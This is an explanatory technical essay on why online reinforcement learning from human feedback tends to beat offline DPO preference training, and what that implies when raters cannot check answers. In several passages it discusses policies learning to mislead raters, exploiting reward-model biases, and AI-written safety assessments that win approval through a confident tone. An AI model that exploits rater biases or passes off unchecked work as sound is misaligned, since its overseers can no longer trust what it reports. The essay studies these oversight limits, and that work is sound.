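# Why online reinforcement learning beats offline preference training, and what the reasons imply when raters cannot check the work

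## Online and offline preference training, and the limits of raters

In preference training, developers adjust a language model toward answers that people prefer. It comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate good example answers. Most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, so developers collect comparisons and train on them.

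There are two ways to train a model on human comparisons of answers. Offline training fits the model directly to a fixed set of comparisons. Online training has the model write new answers as it goes, scores them (usually with a second network trained on the comparisons) and updates the model on the scores. Online training costs more and breaks more easily, but it usually produces a better model, by margins given in the next section. Researchers disagree about why, and the disagreement matters most for tasks where raters cannot tell which answer is right.

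The policy, written π, is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the same model before preference training.

### From a comparison to a score

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that applies to both online and offline preference training. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology, a reason and a new date. The other tells the student to say that they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. A rater picks the polite response. The prompt, the winning response $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$ make one item of preference data.

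In practice, preference labels tend to come in batches. To train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

Both routes then lean on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a score $r(x,y)$, that a rater perceives each score plus some random noise, and that the rater picks whichever looks higher. If the noise follows a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the chance that the winner wins is

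$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If 73 of 100 raters prefer the polite reply, the gap in scores that fits this is about 1, since σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 5 to both scores changes none of them. The model also assumes that one ordering fits all raters, but the majority's preferences may not form an ordering. As Zeng and colleagues point out, three raters can each rank three answers consistently while the majority prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

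A reward model is a network that learns these scores. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from the fine-tuned language model by removing its output layer and putting in one that gives a single number. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

If a reward model gives the two email replies the same score, its loss on that pair is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if the model scores the preferred reply 1 point higher than the other, and rises to 1.31 if it scores the preferred reply 1 point lower.

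### The online route

With a reward model in hand, developers look for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favors responses that the reference policy rarely gave. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for including it. The reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

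The classic optimizer here is proximal policy optimization (PPO). For the email prompt, the policy writes a fresh response, perhaps a graceful apology that blames an invented family emergency. The reward model scores it, and PPO subtracts the KL penalty. PPO then compares the result with the prediction of a second network, the value network. It raises the probability of the response's tokens (word pieces) if the result is higher than predicted and lowers it if the result is lower. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change the policy much in any one update.

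No human ever reads the invented emergency. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues fed to PPO carried no human labels at all.

Online DPO is a simpler loop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which each round samples several responses per prompt, scores them with the reward model, takes the highest-scoring as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser, and applies the DPO loss (explained next). The next round starts from the updated policy. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes versions that replace the reward model with a language model that picks the better of two responses.

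### The offline route

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, starts from the same objective and removes the reward model by algebra. For any reward r, the policy that maximizes the objective exactly is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice. But the equation can run backwards, giving the reward in terms of the policy:

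$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. Substituting into the reward model's loss leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

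That is an ordinary classification loss on a fixed dataset, so training requires no sampling. Each step pushes the probability of the winning response up and that of the losing response down, with the strongest push on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ works as an implicit reward model, whereas an explicit reward model has its own output layer.

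Online training and DPO have the same target for the two email replies. With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 1 means that the best online policy multiplies the odds of the polite reply over the rude one by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. This factor is spread over all the tokens of both replies, so the change per token is much smaller. DPO, fitted to the same 73 in 100 raters who prefer the polite reply, needs β times the change in log odds to equal 1, which gives the same factor. The two methods differ on the third reply, which invents a family emergency. Online training scores that reply, but the DPO loss has no term for it, so its probability drifts as a side effect of changes to the other two.

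### Why the online advantage is puzzling

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between the two methods. Offline training uses real human labels, but on a fixed set of responses that may look little like the policy's own, while online training uses the policy's own responses, but with labels from a reward model. Given this trade-off, it isn't obvious that online training should win. In most reinforcement learning, it wins because the learner acts and receives the real reward, as a program does when it plays a game and sees the final score. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) notes that this reason doesn't apply here, because the reward model was trained on the same comparisons that the offline learner had.

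Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, sharpen the point with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If Z depends on X only by way of Y, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does:

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

The reward model is trained on the preference data, so the model and its labels can't contain more information about what the raters prefer than the data does, and they may contain less. Sampling from the policy adds text but no human judgments. Given the reward model, one could in principle calculate the best policy without drawing any samples.

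Swamy and colleagues also prove that the two routes produce the same policy, regardless of the amount of data, if reward models and policies can express exactly the same set of reward functions, both optimizations reach their true optimum, and the policy class contains that optimum.

Online training's advantage is puzzling only while the human labels stay fixed. Ouyang and colleagues mention that developers can collect new comparisons on the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model. Those comparisons add human information, so it would not be surprising if they helped.

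Online training can still do better, because the inequality limits only how much information is present, and a real network, with finite data and imperfect optimization, may use only part of it. The competing explanations all concern that shortfall. Swamy and colleagues favor the view that a reward is simpler to learn than a policy, so learning a reward model first narrows the search to policies that are best for some simple reward. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) supports a second explanation, that explicit reward models generalize better than implicit ones to responses outside the preference data. The third is that a fixed dataset covers too few of the responses that the policy comes to give, while online training keeps sampling them. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026)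 develops this argument mathematically.

### Three rewards

The discussion so far assumes that the labels are accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of "reward". (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the online route.) The true reward is what the developers want, such as a correct answer or a working program. Establishing it typically takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training. The rater reward is what an individual rater approves in the minutes available. The training reward is a cheap automatic stand-in, usually a reward model's score.

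The student's invented emergency shows how they differ. A developer who wants honest advice gives it a low true reward, but a hurried rater, who cannot know the emergency is fictional, may well like it. The training reward depends on what the reward model learned from the other polite apologies in its data.

So there are two gaps. The first is between training reward and rater reward, and better reward models and more labels can narrow it. As stated, all three explanations of the online advantage concern this gap, because they are about how closely a policy ends up matching what raters approve. The second gap is between what raters approve and what they should approve. It affects offline training just as much, since the labels come from the same people.

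### Random and systematic error

The second gap is a matter of rater competence, which is how closely the rater reward agrees with the true reward on a given kind of task, with the time and tools the rater has. The same programmer may be competent with an hour and a debugger but not with three minutes and a printout.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines random error as variation that pushes labels in no consistent direction, and systematic error as consistent, predictable deviation. Raters make random errors when they are tired and click the wrong button, and systematic errors when they keep choosing the more confident of two answers.

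More labels reduce random rater error. If each rater independently picks the better answer 70% of the time, one label is wrong 30% of the time, a majority of five is wrong 16% of the time, and a majority of 25 is wrong less than 2% of the time. But if a fluent answer has a flaw that only 3 in 10 raters notice, and the other 7 choose it, a majority of 25 picks the wrong answer 98% of the time, up from 70% with one label. Irving (2025) makes the same distinction in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, arguing that enough sampling overcomes noise in human judgments, while systematic error needs a separate remedy.

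The Bradley-Terry model has a slot for random error, the noise term, and none for the systematic kind. Write $r^*$ for the true reward and suppose that all raters share a bias $b(x,y)$, say a bonus for sounding sure. They then compare $r^* + b$, and the chance that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ becomes

$$\sigma\big([r^*+b](x,y_1) - [r^*+b](x,y_2)\big).$$

With unlimited data, a perfect learner recovers $r^* + b$, up to a constant for each prompt, but it cannot separate $r^*$ from $b$ using the comparisons alone. This is true of both DPO and an explicit reward model, because they fit the same likelihood.

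The known biases of raters are mundane. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that some raters mistake length for helpfulness and some prefer fluent wrong answers. Wen and colleagues add that raters can be swayed by flattery and miss subtle errors. Agreement among raters is only weak evidence that they are right, because, as *Bridging the Gap* (2023) observes of annotators in general, they may all agree and still be wrong. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which gives some indication of their noise and differences of taste but very little of any bias they shared.

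Some errors don't fit neatly into either of the two kinds. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers labels that shift with the rater's condition during a session. These shifts might average out over many raters on different days, but they might not if the same working conditions wear all the raters down in the same way.

### What raters can check

How much systematic error to expect depends on the task. Four grades are enough here.

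- Raters can check some tasks unaided. Anyone who reads the two replies to the professor can tell which is more courteous.
- Others they can check with time or tools. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of code whose behavior human judges cannot work out by reading it. A rater who runs the code on good test cases can often find out.
- Some tasks raters can check only in easier versions. A rater may grade school algebra reliably and be lost in a graduate-level derivation. Training on that rater's labels has to count on easy-to-hard generalization, meaning correct behavior on hard tasks after labels for easier ones only.
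- And some they cannot check at all. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about safety assessments of new AI systems that AI agents put together from their own research. Such work is full of what they call fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

A task's grade depends on who is rating it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* uses this to propose experiments on tasks that specialists can do but unaided non-specialists cannot, so that the specialists' answers can stand in for the true reward. This method does not work for tasks in the last grade, because nobody knows the correct answers.

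The experiments on the online advantage mostly used tasks from the top of this list. Tang and colleagues used summaries, chatbot conversations, and comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, and Swamy and colleagues used summaries. Raters can judge most of this material by reading it, so we can only infer how the results apply to the third and fourth grades.

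## The explanation that a reward is simpler to learn than a policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that online training should gain nothing over offline training, yet they measure a clear gain. To explain what the proof left out, they propose that a network needs less data, or a simpler circuit, to score responses than to produce good ones. They call this a generation-verification gap. The gap concerns what networks can learn, so a response that a network can easily learn to score may still be hard for a person to check.

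### Why the two routes should agree

The proof is short. Leave out the reference policy for now, and let a policy's implicit reward be the plain log probability of a response:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y\mid x).$$

Offline training finds the policy whose implicit reward makes the raters' choices most likely, and reward-model training finds the reward function that does the same. Suppose the reward models can express every function of the form $\log \pi$ and no others. Then both methods choose from the same candidates by the same criterion, so the best reward model is $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that offline training finds.

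Online training still has to turn $\hat r$ into a policy. With no reference policy to stay near, it maximizes expected reward plus entropy, which is a bonus for spreading probability over many responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] + H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi(y\mid x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

This reaches its maximum of zero when the two policies match, so the best π is $\hat\pi$. Sampling and scoring therefore lead to the same policy that offline training reached directly.

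The argument so far requires only matching classes and exact optimization. The remaining assumption, that the policy class contains the best of all possible policies, is needed once the reference policy is included, because the ideal policy is then a product of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and a reward term. A class of networks that can express each factor may not be able to express their product. The proof does not depend on which responses the comparisons cover.

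With a finite dataset, many functions may fit the raters' choices equally well. The theorem shows that the two routes share the same set of best solutions, but not which of those solutions a real training run will reach. The hypothesis below depends on this limit of the theorem.

The March 2025 preprint by Swamy and colleagues has a related result about supervised fine-tuning. SPIN, an online method, treats the example answer as the winner and a fresh sample from the policy as the loser. The preprint shows that a linear version of SPIN makes, on average, exactly the same updates as ordinary imitation of the examples, so the sampling adds nothing without a separately learned reward.

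### The gap on summaries

To test this in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarize forum posts. They started the offline policy and the reward model from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and trained both on the same 93,000 or so human comparisons. Both routes used the DPO loss, so the online route was online DPO, with 25 sampled summaries of each post. OpenAI's gpt-4o judged each trained policy's summaries against human-written ones on 600 test posts. The win rates are percentages averaged over three training runs.

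| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO, one pass through the data | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO from the fine-tuned model takes as many gradient steps as one pass of offline DPO and scores about 6 points higher at both sizes. Swamy and colleagues put a lot of effort into tuning the offline baseline, which scores well above the offline results in earlier papers.

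With 600 test posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, and extra training runs don't remove the part of that error that comes from the choice of posts. A 6-point gap that appears at both model sizes is hard to attribute to this error. The 1.4-point difference between the two online variants at 2.8B is probably noise.

The 7-point gap between two offline passes (52.2) and an offline pass followed by an online one (59.3) is harder to interpret, because the reference model differs. Both offline passes penalize the policy for moving away from the fine-tuned model. The online pass uses the offline DPO policy as its reference instead, so at the same β it can move further from the fine-tuned model, which may account for some of the 7 points.

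Online training might also have found a quirk in gpt-4o's judgments. The preprint includes a check that doesn't use a judge. Swamy and colleagues computed how well each policy fits the human comparisons, minus a KL penalty, and an online round still improved on the offline policy.

The training in these experiments is less online than the term usually implies, because Swamy and colleagues sampled one batch from the starting policy and didn't sample again as the policy changed. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scale based on s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the responses, with s = 1 being fully online. A single batch is near the offline end. The experiments therefore isolate the effect of having an explicit reward model label the policy's own responses, but they don't show how much continuous sampling would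 add.

### Other explanations for the gap

Swamy and colleagues consider five rival explanations. They use the information argument from the previous section to argue against one of them, that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves, and they test most of the others by experiment.

Perhaps extra samples make the optimization easier even when they add no information, just as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier. If so, adding still more samples should help. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training, and the win rates rose only slightly, from 56.1 to 56.6 and from 60.8 to 61.2.

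Perhaps reward models benefit more than policies do from varied data. The human comparisons cover summaries from many models, so Swamy and colleagues tested this with narrower data, using only pairs that the fine-tuned policy wrote and gpt-4o labeled. Offline DPO on these pairs scored 56.8, and a further round of online training raised the score to 65.2, so narrow data didn't remove the advantage of online training.

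In the same experiment, online DPO from the fine-tuned model scored 58.8, only 2 points above offline DPO with the same number of steps. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the online run only relabels the same kind of samples with a reward model. But the coverage explanation also predicts this result, since most of the one-round advantage disappears once the offline data come from the policy itself.

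Swamy and colleagues address coverage more directly when they discuss a theorem by Song and colleagues (2024). Under that theorem, offline methods need data covering more of the possible responses for the KL penalty to work. Swamy and colleagues grant that this contributes, but reply that their online and offline runs used the same penalty and still differed. The reply seems weak to the extent that the online runs applied the penalty to the policy's own samples, since the theorem is about that difference.

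The last competing explanation is that explicit reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues didn't rule this out, but they found that explicit reward models were already better on familiar ones. On held-out human comparisons, the explicit reward model at 1.4B scored a likelihood of 0.593, where chance is 0.5. An implicit reward model without a reference policy scored 0.567, and DPO's scored 0.526. The order was the same at 2.8B, and also when each model picked the best of up to 25 new summaries. Better generalization therefore seems to be at least partly a result of whatever makes explicit reward models better on familiar responses, and that still needs explaining.

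### A simple reward first, then a smaller search

The hypothesis that Swamy and colleagues failed to refute starts from the claim that, for many tasks, the reward is a simpler function than the policy that maximizes it. In the preprint's example of a maze, a network may need only some routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall, each preferred to anything else, to learn the reward, but to learn the policy from comparisons it needs data that determine which way to turn in every cell.

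Writing has a similar structure, since a language model picks one token at a time and the right choice depends on everything that could follow. Write s for the prompt and the text so far, and a for the next token. The best policy picks a with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ continuing } (s,a)} e^{r(x,y)}.$$

Say the reply to the professor can open with "Sorry" or "Unfortunately", and each opening has three possible endings. The finished replies score 2, 0 and 0 after "Sorry", and 1, 1 and 1 after "Unfortunately". Q, the log of the sum of the exponentials of these scores, is then 2.24 for "Sorry" and 2.10 for "Unfortunately", so the policy should open with "Sorry" about 54% of the time. An explicit reward model only has to score finished replies. DPO's implicit reward is a sum of log probabilities over tokens, so fitting it means fitting these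 sums over possible endings at every position of a summary up to 53 tokens long.

This is how Swamy and colleagues answer an obvious worry about their own theorem. Every reward corresponds to a best policy and the other way round, so how can one be harder to learn? Their reply is that a one-to-one correspondence can be cheap to compute in one direction and expensive in the other, and getting from a reward to its policy takes reinforcement learning. (Verifying through an implicit reward need not require learning to generate, however: Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained one that recognized certain routes through a graph while the underlying model never produced a correct one.)

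A reward function's simplicity does not by itself make it easier to learn. In the simplest textbook bounds, the data a learner needs grow with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, so cutting a million candidates to a thousand would roughly halve the data. But the reward model and the policy are networks of about the same size, so they have about the same number of candidates. The hypothesis must therefore also assume that networks trained by gradient descent tend to settle on simple functions, and need fewer examples to find them, however many complicated functions they could express. Many experiments support some bias toward simple functions, although researchers disagree about its cause.

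That premise reconciles the hypothesis with the equivalence theorem. Both routes have the same set of best solutions, but training a reward model tends toward those with a simple reward, while fitting a policy directly tends toward simple policies. A policy that is best for a simple reward may itself be complex.

Reward-model training finds a reward function in the set of simple ones, $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}}$, and reinforcement learning finds the best policy for it. Online training can therefore only return a policy that is best for some simple reward, while offline training has to search through all policies. In learning theory, a proper learner must choose its answer from the class known to contain the target, while an improper learner may choose from a larger class. Improper learning can save computation, but searching the larger class may require more data. On this view, offline training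 is improper, and reinforcement learning on a reward model is the most convenient known way to make the learning proper.

A second theorem supports the last step by showing that if the policy class contains the best policy for every reward in $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}}$, online training gives the same result as fitting the comparisons while allowing only those policies. The theorem holds for any subset of rewards, simple or complicated, so whether reward models end up among the simple ones is an empirical question.

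For summaries, the most direct evidence comes from varying the size of the reward model. Swamy and colleagues had a policy generate up to 25 summaries and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. A reward model much smaller than the 6.9B policy chose almost as well as one of the same size, and a large reward model was no better than a small one at choosing among the 1.4B policy's summaries. A larger policy did write better summaries, however. These results are consistent with the reward being simple to learn, but also with noise in the shared training labels limiting all the reward models, so that extra size couldn't help.

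Small scorers are not always sufficient. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports training a 1.7B model to evaluate its own answers to mathematical problems. The model learned to do this only to a limited extent. The policy did not improve when trained on the model's scores, but it did improve when trained with a 32B reward model.

### Taking the gap away

The hypothesis predicts that online training would lose its advantage if scoring were as hard as writing, which the simpler explanations don't obviously predict. Swamy and colleagues tried two ways of making the two tasks equally hard.

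One test made the writing easier by asking for two-word summaries. When a response is a single choice, Q and the reward are the same, and a two-word summary is close to a single choice. There were no human comparisons for this task, so gpt-4o wrote the pairs, labeled them, and judged the results on 6,000 test posts. Offline DPO raised the 1.4B model's win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%. Adding an online round raised it to 23.2%, a gain of 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 points for full-length summaries.

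The other was to make the scoring harder. ROUGE-L roughly counts how many words of a reference summary appear, in order, in a new summary. Swamy and colleagues used it to label pairs and to grade the results, but neither the reward model nor the policy was given the reference. To score perfectly, a reward model would have to store the reference for every post, and it could then simply output that reference. Offline DPO scored 0.354 and the online round 0.352. A second offline pass scored 0.358, so there was still room to improve.

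Both results came out as the hypothesis predicted, which supports it, but each can be explained another way. There are far fewer two-word summaries than 50-token ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better, and the coverage explanation also predicts a smaller online advantage. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model isn't given the reference and can only guess, so any explanation that requires a good reward model for online training to help also predicts no gain. So the test can't distinguish a complicated reward from one that the data barely reveal.

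The ROUGE-L result is evidence against coverage as the whole explanation. The pairs labeled with ROUGE-L and the narrow pairs labeled by gpt-4o both came from the fine-tuned policy, but an online round after offline DPO added 8.4 points with gpt-4o's labels and nothing with ROUGE-L's. The comparison is imperfect because each ROUGE-L pair was the best and worst of 25 samples, while each gpt-4o pair was just two samples. Still, the change in reward seems to have made the difference.

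This evidence comes from one dataset and from models of at most 6.9 billion parameters. Apart from ROUGE-L and the likelihood checks, the experiments measure success by gpt-4o's approval, which is closer to a rater reward than to a true one. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found the least evidence against this hypothesis, which seems about right.

### When the networks cannot express the answer

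Swamy and colleagues' mechanism depends on limited data. They expect the gap to vanish with unlimited comparisons, because the data would determine the policy everywhere. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, add a mechanism that more data wouldn't remove. They suppose that the networks may be unable to express the right answer, and ask which approach does better given infinite data and perfect optimization. They measure performance by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

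| | Reward models can express the true reward | Reward models cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policies can express the best policy | The two routes tie | Offline DPO is at least as good |
| Policies cannot | Reward model plus RL is at least as good | Either can win; they tie if the two classes match |

When the policy class is too weak but the reward class is not, reinforcement learning with a correct reward model can still find the best policy in that class. DPO uses the same limited capacity to fit comparisons and may end up with a worse policy. When only the reward class is too weak, reinforcement learning optimizes the wrong reward, while DPO can still reach the best policy. Shi and colleagues expect weak policies to be the more common problem, because a policy has to represent Q, while a reward model of the same size has to represent only the reward.

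Shi and colleagues also prove that online DPO can beat both routes when the reward and policy classes match and neither can represent its target. That result doesn't explain the advantage Swamy and colleagues measured, because the proof assumes that the labels on the policy's new responses follow the true preferences, which in practice would mean asking people again.

The experiments used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), with a second GPT-2 model standing in for the true reward. The reward-model route did better than DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen. DPO did better when most of the reward model was frozen, and also when both restrictions were applied together.

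For limited data, Shi and colleagues supply something that Swamy and colleagues lack, a case where one can prove that the reward is cheaper to learn. Responses have two tokens, and the part of the reward that depends on the first token uses only k of d features. A reward model can exploit this. A policy can't, because its choice of first token also has to take into account what may follow, and that spreads over all d features. With n comparisons, and leaving out constants, the squared error in the learned reward shrinks as

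$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{ for the reward model,}\qquad \frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for DPO.}$$

Shi and colleagues cite measurements in which k was between 4.2% and 7.5% of d. If d is 1,000 and k is 50, then $k \log d$ is about 345, so the reward model would need roughly a third of the data.

This rate is for an estimator that limits how many features it uses, which generally requires searching through subsets of them. For a method that is practical to compute, Shi and colleagues prove only that the error is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. Their lower bound for DPO applies when n is at least about d², where the practical method's guarantee is weaker than DPO's. So the proof shows that a gap can exist, but not whether ordinary training would benefit from it. Their experiments suggest that it can, because explicit reward models trained on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from a safety dataset outperformed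 DPO's implicit ones as the data became scarcer.

Shi and colleagues count Swamy and colleagues' work as support, but they interpret the ROUGE-L test differently. They say the online round failed because the policy class couldn't express the best policy, and they prove that online DPO may be no better than offline DPO in that case. Their result fits the test only loosely, because it assumes that the reward models can express the true reward. A network given only the post and the summary cannot compute the summary's overlap with a reference it was never given.

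### More data, larger models and other tasks

In the preprint, the gap hardly changed with the amount of data, which one might not expect if limited data cause it. As Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons, online DPO stayed 10 to 12 points ahead (a wider gap than the 6 points in the later version's main comparison). They reply that more data may let the reward model learn a more complicated reward, which is still simpler than its policy, and that summarization may need far more data before the gap closes. This could be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to disprove, since a shrinking gap would have fitted it as well.

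Model size may matter more. *Aletheia* (2026) trains models to judge code and compares offline DPO with GRPO, an online method that scores each response against the average of a group. GRPO led by 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.65 points at 14 billion. These models were learning to judge, so this isn't a replication, but it suggests that results from small models can overstate the benefit of online training.

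He et al. report results that are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. They trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, and tracked each policy as it moved away from the reference policy. DPO kept getting better at ordering held-out pairs, but the win rate of its own responses peaked and then fell. If the difficulty of learning to verify were holding DPO back, its responses should have improved as its ordering did. With GRPO on a reward model, reward and win rate rose together. Yet close to the reference policy, DPO had the higher win rate for the same KL divergence. Because the offline disadvantage appeared only after the policy had moved some distance, it looks more like a coverage problem.

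*CroCo* (2026) reports that offline DPO beat online DPO on Danish tasks. Offline DPO raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average score by about 0.6, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. The paper explains that a policy that keeps training against live scores learns to exploit the reward model's biases. But the offline run used the model's own responses, labeled in advance by a reward model, which is close to what Swamy and colleagues call online. Read this way, the two results are compatible, and both suggest that a single round of reward-model labels on the policy's own responses can be useful.

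Swamy and colleagues expect the online advantage to grow in extended conversations and in agentic work, where a model takes many actions in a row, because planning makes the policy more complicated while the reward may stay simple. Of the hypothesis's predictions, this one would support it most if confirmed, but they did not test it.

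## Easy to verify for the model and easy to verify for the rater

People often defend training on human ratings by saying that "verification is easier than generation", which can mean two things. Swamy and colleagues propose that a network learns to score responses more easily than it learns to write good ones (the learner's verification gap). The phrase can also mean that a person needs less effort or skill to judge a response correctly than to produce it (the rater's verification gap). Both are usually true for everyday writing, so they are easy to confuse, but on hard tasks one can be true without the other.

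The two gaps also have different targets, because a network learns to predict the labels, whatever they are based on, while a rater is supposed to judge what is true.

| | Raters can judge answers more easily than write them | Raters cannot |
|---|---|---|
| A network can learn the labels more easily than it can learn to write | A courteous reply to the professor | A long safety assessment, labeled by raters who approve a rigorous tone |
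| A network cannot | Word overlap with a reference summary that only the rater holds | The sum of two 900-digit numbers, which one checks by redoing it |

The sum is an example from Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). The word-overlap task is Swamy and colleagues' ROUGE-L test, with a person added who has the reference summary and can count the matching words.

The safety assessment is the worrying case, because raters who can't follow the argument may approve documents that cite many experiments in a measured voice. A network could probably learn to recognize such documents from a modest number of comparisons, and writing them is harder than recognizing them. Swamy and colleagues' explanation therefore predicts an online advantage, as it does for the polite email. It requires only that the reward behind the labels is simple. If raters share a bias $b$, that reward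 is $r^* + b$, which can be simple even when the true reward $r^*$ is very complicated.

### How large the gap is in models

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's answers improve when a verifier filters them. For a generator f and a verifier g, they define

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f),$$

where J is average accuracy, $\hat u_g$ is the verifier's score, and w turns scores into weights, for instance by keeping only answers above a threshold. Say a model answers a question about a babysitter's pay five times and gets it right three times. The verifier accepts three of the answers, two of them right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 points.

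They drew 128 answers to each question from models that had only been through pretraining. On school mathematics, the smallest models had no useful gap when they checked their own answers. Among larger models, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with pretraining compute, at least for some ways of asking the model to verify. Song and colleagues also paired different generators and verifiers. These are the gaps in percentage points for the Qwen-2 family:

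| Model that writes | 0.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | +3.4 | +13.4 | +24.9 |
| 7B | +4.9 | +4.7 | +11.5 |
| 72B | −4.1 | +1.0 | +2.4 |

When the smallest model, at 0.5B parameters, checked the largest model's answers, filtering made them worse. A stronger generator makes fewer errors, and those errors are harder to spot. A human rater who doesn't understand the work well enough to check it is in a similar position to the small model.

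Two other tasks show that checking may not be easier than solving for a model, even when it is easier in theory. A sudoku is quick to check but, in its general form, hard to solve. On 4-by-4 puzzles, Qwen-2 models of up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing from checking their own solutions, while the 72B model's accuracy rose from 8.8% to about 26%. On trivia, no Qwen-2 model gained as much as a percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that checking adds little there because a model either knows a fact or doesn't.

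Song and colleagues asked models to verify without training them to do it, whereas the simpler-reward explanation is about how much data a network needs to *learn* to verify. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) come closer to testing that in *The Future of Facts*. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, using ten paraphrases of each and no questions. After each pass through the data, they tested whether the model could state a fact, and whether it could accept the true version and reject a false one. Models in every family learned to verify facts before they learned to state them. With too little data a model could do neither, and with enough data most could do both, so the gap between the two abilities opened and then usually closed.

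The two designs differ in where the answers came from, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the trivia result. Song and colleagues had models check their own answers, and a model that half-remembers a fact may well accept the mistake it has just made. Davidson and colleagues supplied the answers from outside. They also tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 this way, using real basketball scores from around 2013. The model gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of true scores, and rejected 88% of altered ones.

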